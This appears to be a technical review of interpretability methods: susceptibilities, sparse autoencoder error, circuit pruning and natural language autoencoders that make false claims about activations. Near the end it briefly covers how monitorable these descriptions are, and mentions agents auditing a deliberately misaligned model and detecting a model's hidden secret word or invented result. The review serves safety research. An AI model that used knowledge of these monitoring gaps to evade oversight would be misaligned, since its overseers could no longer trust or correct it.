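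The analysis succeeded in recovering structure without access to the heads' known roles, but this was a small test. People still had to recognise the pattern as the induction circuit, which was easier because they already knew that the model had one.

The responses can also show that a head treats the same token differently depending on how it is used. In scientific papers, one head in the first layer had positive responses to "to" as an ordinary word and negative responses to it as part of a mathematical command. A single score per head for each token would have averaged the two.

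Baker and colleagues repeated the dataset-level measurements at 29 points during training to follow how this structure develops. An analysis of the results over time again separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a further study by Wang and colleagues (2025), in which responses to particular patterns, such as repeated sequences and brackets, were small at the start of training and then grew quickly. One would expect this if the responses reflect learned structure.

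### Hundreds of clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues then studied Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 datasets and estimated every attention head's response to each token, which gave a list of responses for each of the 780,000 tokens. They linked each token to the tokens with the most similar lists and searched for well-separated groups. They measured separation by conductance, the share of a group's links that lead outside it. For example, if a group's members have 200 links in total, counting links between two members twice, and 20 lead outside, the conductance is 0.1.

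The researchers found 510 groups. Asterisks used for multiplication and for italics fell into different groups, as did the opening brackets in "f(x)" and in a list of multiple-choice answers. Different tokens with the same function often fell into the same group. One group contained the letters "h", "u", "y", "o" and "w" as variables after a multiplication sign, and another contained "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A language model labelled the groups and the researchers checked the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 groups, one theme described more than 90% of the examples.

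Gordon and colleagues explain the groups by treating the training data as a mixture of patterns, such as "a closing tag follows an opening tag". Two tokens should have similar responses if they follow their contexts for similar reasons. Tokens can also be in the same group because the model has never learned to distinguish them.

Sparse autoencoders had a matching feature for 259 of the 510 groups (50.8%). A feature counted as a match if it was unusually active on the group's tokens but not on those of other, randomly chosen groups. The autoencoders were trained on a different model, Pythia-70M, which may have lowered the figure. It is also hard to say what a perfect figure would be, because each token belongs to at most one group but can activate several features.

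The results of both methods might still reflect the text rather than the network. Wang and colleagues found that the responses start small, which is evidence against this. But Gordon and colleagues rescaled each head's responses to have the same spread before forming the groups, which removes differences in overall size. Even very small responses in an untrained network might therefore form groups, so the random-weights control that researchers used on autoencoders would be useful here too.

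The groups also appeared in larger models. Gordon and colleagues took the groups from Pythia-14M and measured their conductance using responses from models with between 31 million and 1.4 billion parameters. It was well below 1 in every model, whereas random sets of tokens scored about 1. But when they searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 groups. Larger models may respond to more patterns, which would blur the groups, or the sampling may be worse with more weights. Baker and colleagues do not expect principal component analysis alone to be enough for larger models, and nobody has demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

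### Choosing training data from the table

*Patterning* (2026) runs the calculation in reverse, by starting from a desired change in the components and looking for data that would produce it. Let X be the table, dq a small change in the proportions of the data and dμ the resulting change in the averages of φ_C. Then

dμ = nβ × X × dq

and the task is to solve for dq. Sometimes no solution exists. In the small table above, moving data towards repeats lowers head A's average and raises head B's by the same amount, so no mixture of the two kinds of text can raise both.

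In other cases a solution exists but is hard to estimate. The pattern that identified the induction heads in the second layer accounted for 0.39% of the variation, compared with 99.14% for the pattern shared by all the heads. A pattern's strength is proportional to the square root of its share, so moving the network along the induction pattern takes a change in the data about √(99.14/0.39) = 16 times as large as moving it equally far along the shared pattern. Weak patterns also magnify errors. The required change is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the pattern's strength, and an error of δ in the estimate of σ makes this multiplier wrong by about δ/σ². For σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the correct multiplier is 100 and the error is about 10. Elliott and Murfet recommend a version of the calculation that limits the influence of weak patterns.

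*Patterning* describes two experiments. The first targeted the induction circuit by changing how much each token counted in the training loss, according to its score on the induction pattern. Tokens with scores below a cutoff received a new weight, which varied between training runs, while those with high scores kept a weight of 1. The second used a task in which a network must decide whether brackets balance. The researchers compared how two solutions to the task responded to each example, looked at the examples with the largest differences, and designed new training data based on what those examples had in common.

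Training a network on altered data is a much stronger test of the table than recognising a known circuit in it, because it actually changes the data. But in these experiments the researchers took only the direction of the change from the table and chose its size themselves. In the bracket task they also had to describe the extreme examples in words, so the outcome depends on their judgement as well as on the table.

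### From data to component, and from component to output

A susceptibility measures how the quantity attached to a component would change if the training data changed. Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to explain why one head in the first layer had an unusually negative response to computer code. The head was more sensitive to spaces than a typical neighbour, and code contains many spaces. By their figures, this difference in sensitivity accounts for about 17,000 of the 60,000 gap between the two heads' total negative responses.

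Although this inference rests on a covariance, it avoids the usual problem of confounders because the researchers have defined exactly how the distribution of weights depends on the training data. The covariance therefore equals the effect of changing the data. The remaining doubt is whether that distribution describes training.

Baker and colleagues compared the susceptibilities of individual tokens with the change in loss when they set a head's output to zero, and found almost no correlation. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities provide new information. It also means that susceptibilities are a poor guide to the effect of removing the head.

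The two kinds of experiment are mathematically connected. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that a change to a component's weights affects the rest of the network only through the component's output. Recording the change in that output and patching it into the original network therefore gives exactly the same prediction as altering the weights. One could take weights sampled by SGLD, find the changes they cause in a head's output on a chosen prompt, and test which part of those changes affects the answer. A susceptibility alone combines the effects of many such changes into one number.

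Components that can replace each other remain hard to find. In the earlier example where y = min(a + b, 1) and both units are 1, small changes to the weights that produce a leave y at 1. The loss does not change, so φ for that unit and every entry in its row of the table are always zero. Although the table covers many changes to the data, the sampling for each row still disturbs only one component at a time.

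Researchers can also replace φ_C with the loss on a chosen text. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the loss on whole datasets in this way. The resulting measurement estimates how training data affects predictions, but not how the components in between respond.

### Does the theory describe real networks?

Timaeus interprets these measurements using singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. In a simple statistical model, the loss near the best weights is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. In a neural network, one can often change several weights together without changing what the network computes, so the lowest points may form a valley or a more complicated shape. The theory describes this shape with a number λ, called the learning coefficient. As the amount of data grows, nβ⟨L − L(w*)⟩ approaches λ, which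 is d/2 for a bowl with d weights. A susceptibility is roughly the rate at which a component's own learning coefficient changes as the training data changes.

*My criticism of singular learning theory* argues that the theory cannot explain why networks do well on new data, because it ignores which function each setting of the weights computes. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* replies that the theory does take this into account. Another participant in the discussion accepted that a full explanation would also need some fact specific to neural networks. Susceptibilities do not depend on how this dispute is resolved, since they describe a network that has already been trained.

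Dmitry Vaintrob raises a more relevant objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that the theory is correct when the amount of data goes to infinity and the network stays the same size. But the amount of data needed could, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of weights, and real networks have a great many weights. The theory also requires the loss to be exactly flat in some directions, and a small imperfection in the network or its data can remove that flatness.

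Vaintrob gives the example of approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory works if the strengths of the matrix's independent directions divide cleanly into large ones and zeros. In real networks, he says, the strength of the i-th direction falls roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the thousandth direction still has 6% of the strength of the first, and the next one is almost as strong. There is no natural cutoff, and he reports that the theory's predictions fail badly in this case. He describes his argument as a sketch that leaves out much of the mathematics.

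Vaintrob does not think this undermines the susceptibility experiments, which he praises. He regards them as measurements in the style of statistical physics that work whether or not the theory applies. Elliott and Murfet likewise note that the covariance formula is exact for any distribution of this kind, with any amount of data.

But they also argue that the structured responses in Baker and colleagues' experiments are direct evidence that the loss is not a simple quadratic bowl. This seems too strong. Suppose a head has one weight, v is its displacement from the trained value, and the displacement adds v² to the loss on repeats and nothing to the loss on other text. If each kind of text makes up half the data, the average loss rises by v²/2, which is a quadratic bowl. If v is normally distributed around zero with variance s², the susceptibility is −s⁴/2 for repeats and s⁴/2 for other text.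 The head responds differently to the two kinds of text only because the loss on one is more sharply curved. Structured responses therefore give little support to singular learning theory in particular.

The causal claim depends most on the assumption that the distribution of weights resembles what training would produce. Training, however, follows a path to one set of weights and does not sample from a distribution. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker partly defend the assumption. They model the late stage of stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, the weights settle into a local distribution close to the one that Bayesian theory prescribes, adjusted for how easily training can reach each region. The result holds only if training settles into a stable distribution, and developers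 usually train language models with more elaborate algorithms.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) takes the more direct approach and continues training. It changes the training algorithm instead of the data, and compares the differences between repeated runs from one saved network with those between saved networks. A similar test of susceptibilities would continue training several times on slightly shifted data. If the table is right, each component should change in the predicted direction, and by more than the repeated runs differ from one another.

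## What is lost in making wide measurements readable

Nobody can read the 780,000 lists of responses from Pythia-14M, or the millions of features in a large sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers therefore shorten their measurements by keeping a few active features per token, pruning graphs, choosing a small set of variables, or having a language model write a description. Each step discards information, and researchers can often measure how much.

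### How much a dictionary leaves out

The part of an activation vector that a sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce is its reconstruction error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured this error at one layer of GPT-4, with dictionaries of up to 16 million features. Their autoencoders keep exactly k features active on each token. An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. For a dictionary of n features, they fitted

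error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second does not depend on n. The formula gives the following errors.

| Features in the dictionary | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Second term alone | 0.20 | 0.18 |

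With 32 active features, the largest dictionary misses about 30% of the variation in the activations. Two thirds of that error would remain however large the dictionary was, and halving the other third would take a dictionary about 70 times as large. Allowing more active features lowers the error but gives people more to interpret on every token, and Gao and colleagues found that simple token patterns then explained the features less well. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

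The second term describes a trend and cannot be a true limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible activation. It would then reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature, but nobody would learn anything from it. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted a curve without such a term to text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. The error was proportional to n^(−α), with α between 0.12 and 0.18, so it also fell slowly.

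Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the dictionaries miss by fitting a linear map to predict an autoencoder's error from the original activations. Suppose an activation vector is 3f₁ + 2f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular features, and the dictionary contains only f₁. The error is 2f₂, the vector's component along f₂, so a linear map can predict it exactly. A linear map cannot predict an error that depends on which features occur together.

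In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the best linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the autoencoders' reconstruction error. This predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which is expected if it contained features that the smaller dictionaries had not learned. In the middle layers, the unpredicted part stayed roughly constant over a wide range of dictionary sizes when the number of active features was fixed. New autoencoders trained on the unpredicted part reconstructed it poorly, and the features they found were less interpretable. This part may therefore contain something other than a sparse sum of directions.

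When Engels and colleagues put each part of this remaining error into the model separately, both parts made its predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size. Large dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so a larger dictionary may not help explain an unusual piece of text.

### Why 99% of loss recovered can be a poor result

Researchers often test an autoencoder by replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction and measuring the model's loss. They compare the result with the loss after setting the same activations to zero:

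share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose a model's normal loss is 2, zeroing the activations raises it to 10, and replacing them with the reconstruction raises it to 2.08. The share of the loss recovered is 7.92/8, or 99%. But language models improve slowly with more training. If a tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.1, a rise of 0.08 is equivalent to cutting the compute to 10^(−0.8), or about 16%, of its original amount.

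Gao and colleagues reported that their 16-million-feature autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The 98.2% is measured against zeroing the residual stream, which destroys almost everything the model can do, so even a crude reconstruction scores well.

The average can also hide the disappearance of a particular skill. If the skill matters on one token in 1,000, and the reconstruction adds 5 to the loss on those tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.005. In the example above, that would lower the share recovered by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The 99% standard that Wentworth and Shah debated therefore means little unless we know the baseline and which text the average covers.

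### How much a pruned graph leaves out

Circuits and attribution graphs leave out components instead of features. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give five criteria for a circuit:

- faithfulness: how well it captures the full model's behaviour
- generalisation: whether it works on inputs unlike those used to find it
- completeness: whether it includes every relevant component
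- minimality: whether it avoids unnecessary ones
- interpretability: whether people can understand it

A circuit can do very well on some of these and badly on others. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 9,504 pairs in which a head in one layer could affect a head in a later one. Asiaee's smallest circuit for the indirect object task kept only three heads, and so at most three of those pairs, but restored 96.4% of the behaviour on average. By this measure, the circuit is almost perfectly faithful with 2% of the heads, but it is badly incomplete because it omits the backup heads.

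Attribution graphs start out much larger than a person can read, because they have a node for every active feature at every layer and token. With 20 layers, 10 tokens and 50 active features at each layer and token, a graph would have 10,000 nodes and up to about 50 million edges. A person might manage to read a graph of 50 nodes, which has at most 1,225 edges.

How much of the cause a simplified graph keeps depends on how evenly the contributions are spread. Suppose a logit receives 2 from each of three features and 0.01 from each of 400 others, for a total of 10. A graph of the top three accounts for 60% of the logit with less than 1% of the features. Adding another 40 features would raise this to only 64%.

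The losses also multiply along a path. If the pruned graph accounts for 80% of the input to every feature in it, over three steps it traces 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the influence back to its origin. This particularly affects explanations of multi-step reasoning, which need long paths. An attribution graph also describes a single prompt, so one graph alone cannot show whether an explanation generalises to other prompts.

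### Features of the data or variables of the computation

Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error could contain the wrong variables. In Bushnaq's example of an animal-drawing network, the network computes with fifty quantities, but an autoencoder might instead find features such as "giraffe". In the discussion under the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues, Bushnaq predicted that a larger dictionary would make this worse by adding entries such as "fat giraffe".

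His deeper objection is to sparsity itself. He argued that good summary variables can take any combination of values, as the temperature and volume of a gas can. Only a few sparse features are active at once, so they can't vary this freely. If "giraffe" is active, "elephant" probably isn't, so the two are partly redundant. An efficient network would compress many such features into a few quantities that are nearly always in use, and an autoencoder would then undo the compression and recover the categories in the data.

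Neel Nanda gave the example of a dictionary 16 times as large as the layer. If half its features are interpretable, there are eight times as many interpretable directions as activations, which Nanda took as clear evidence of superposition. Bushnaq replied that this shows only that the data contains many things people recognise, and that the network need not compute with any of them.

Nostalgebraist agreed that an autoencoder with a large dictionary would go wrong on a network that only draws animals, but thought that a dictionary covering a language model's many tasks might have no room for features such as "giraffe". If the model had 10,000 tasks, each with 50 quantities of its own, a dictionary of a million features could hold all 500,000 quantities. Holding 1,000 specific cases for each task would take 10 million features, so the autoencoder might have to learn the quantities rather than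 the cases.

The strength of this argument depends on the dictionary size and the number of active features that researchers choose. The 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 would have room for all 10 million specific cases. An autoencoder limited to 32 active features per token cannot use 50 quantities at once, however large its dictionary is. Both choices push the autoencoder towards features for specific cases, such as "giraffe".

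Later work gives each side some support. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Bussmann and others that larger dictionaries add both features that smaller ones lack and narrower versions of features already there, like "fat giraffe". Mueller and colleagues describe another result that fits Bushnaq's picture, in which language models place the seven days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional space. A dictionary could list a separate feature for each day, although two coordinates are enough to describe all seven.

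However, Mueller and colleagues report that in work by Marks and others, removing sparse features was significantly more effective than removing neurons. Researchers have also changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento by replacing Texas features with California ones. But this kind of replacement would also work in Bushnaq's network. Replacing the "giraffe" direction with the "elephant" direction would change all fifty quantities together, and the network would draw an elephant even though it has no separate variable for elephants.

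A better test would change one quantity without changing the others, or set a combination that never occurs in the data, as in Bushnaq's example of a unicorn. The MIB benchmark is the closest to such a test so far. In it, distributed alignment search was better than sparse features at finding the variables of a known algorithm. This result supports Bushnaq's view, at least for those tasks, though alignment search had the advantage of training on the algorithm it was looking for.

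### Descriptions that contain false claims

Natural language autoencoders go furthest towards readability, because they describe activations in text. One model, the verbaliser, writes the description, and another, the reconstructor, recovers the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained such pairs for three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

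These descriptions helped Anthropic find a cause that nobody had been looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language.

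Individual claims in the descriptions are much less reliable. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text that produced the activation. In another test, it used the description alone to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

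| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Share of the description they occupy | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

Descriptions made up mostly of unsupported claims still contain enough information to identify what comes next. The error rates may be somewhat too high, since a claim about what the model expects could be true of the activation even if the text doesn't support it. But many errors are clear, as when a text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell and the description gave three other names.

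Training rewards only the reconstruction, so it does not remove such errors. A wrong name of the right kind can still point the reconstructor towards the right activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction therefore shows only that the text is enough to identify the activation. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), users still treat the reconstruction score as their main criterion.

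The reward can also ignore true information. The training rescales every activation to length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, then the reconstructor's best guess has an expected squared error of

2 − 2|μ|

Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is zero, so without a description the error is 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the remaining two also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbaliser gains nothing by giving the description.

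Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with a model that uses the description to remove noise from a corrupted activation. The word "horizontal" then helps, because the noisy activation already narrows down the possibilities. On three models, this change kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. With the original method, unsupported claims had become more common as reconstruction improved, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate on their Claude models.

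Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a description could at least help someone choose between a true account and a false one. The judge was the reconstructor, which had access to the real activation and therefore an advantage over any human reader. It picked the true account over accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the false account differed by a single claim, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is consistent with guessing. The test covered one released autoencoder, and only claims that a reader could have checked against the conversation anyway.

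Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because themes and recurring claims were more often true. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. These checks all concern the input text, and nobody has comparable ground truth for claims about what the model intends or believes.

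One could also reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model score the accuracy of each description's claims during training. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the version trained without this reward wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the version trained with it mentioned a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only in a short final phase made claims more accurate with much less vagueness.

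More training on reconstruction does not reliably make descriptions more informative. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became worse at revealing a text's historical period, or how the model had solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction improved. One reason may be that copying the text is a good way to reconstruct an activation. They trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, and it explained 64% of the variance. An autoencoder that read activations from 12 positions explained about 80%, and its descriptions contained, on average, 11.2 consecutive tokens copied from the text.

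Descriptions in words are also harder to trace back to activations than sparse features are. A sparse autoencoder computes a feature's strength from a weighted sum of activations, so anyone can check which activations contributed. The verbaliser is a large language model and may add its own inferences. To find out what in the activation led to a particular phrase, a researcher would have to interpret the verbaliser too.

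### What the alternatives cost

Automated analysis reduces the need to shorten the data, because software can read far more than a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave natural language autoencoders to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents with other tools did. But describing every token of a long transcript takes too much computing, so Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a window of tokens before describing them.

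Averaging over a window of tokens saves computation but weakens brief signals. In a window of 64 tokens, a signal at one token shrinks to 1/64 of its strength. A signal at every token keeps its full strength, while unrelated content, if it varies independently, shrinks to about 1/√64, or 1/8. Bazzani and Mossing saw both effects. Wider windows made it harder to recover a secret word that was clearest at the start of a model's reply. They also made it easier to detect that a model had invented a result, until the window became longer than the invented passage.

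An automated investigation also ends in a report that people must be able to trust. The language models that check descriptions make mistakes, and an exhaustive search will turn up more chance patterns than a narrow one, so researchers still have to test the report's conclusions by intervening on the original model.

The compact variables that Wentworth and Bushnaq prefer would be easier to test because there are fewer of them. Distributed alignment search can find such variables, but the researcher must first propose what they are. Mueller and colleagues recommend this method for checking a specific hypothesis, and sparse features for exploring without one. They consider heads and layers sufficient for locating a behaviour without explaining it.

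A natural hypothesis about what a network represents can mislead, as happened with a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for a representation of black and white pieces. Others later found that the network represents "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", so its representation of the board switches every turn. Each task also needs its own compact variables. If nostalgebraist is right about language models, a complete set would be large and slow to find.

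A third option is to train a network to be easier to read from the start. In a 2025 study, OpenAI researchers trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are forced to be zero so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the network to the parts needed for simple tasks, which left small circuits in which many neurons matched recognisable concepts. In Mueller and colleagues' terms, this improves both minimality and interpretability, whereas pruning an ordinary network often leaves a circuit too tangled to understand.

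Making a network interpretable in this way makes it less capable. Mueller and colleagues had expected this, because a neuron that stands for one concept cannot also help to represent many others. Developers must therefore build a much larger network or accept worse performance. The OpenAI researchers found the same trade-off, and had difficulty keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has. They reported only preliminary results on using sparse networks to explain ordinary ones, so for now the method mostly explains networks built specifically to be interpretable.
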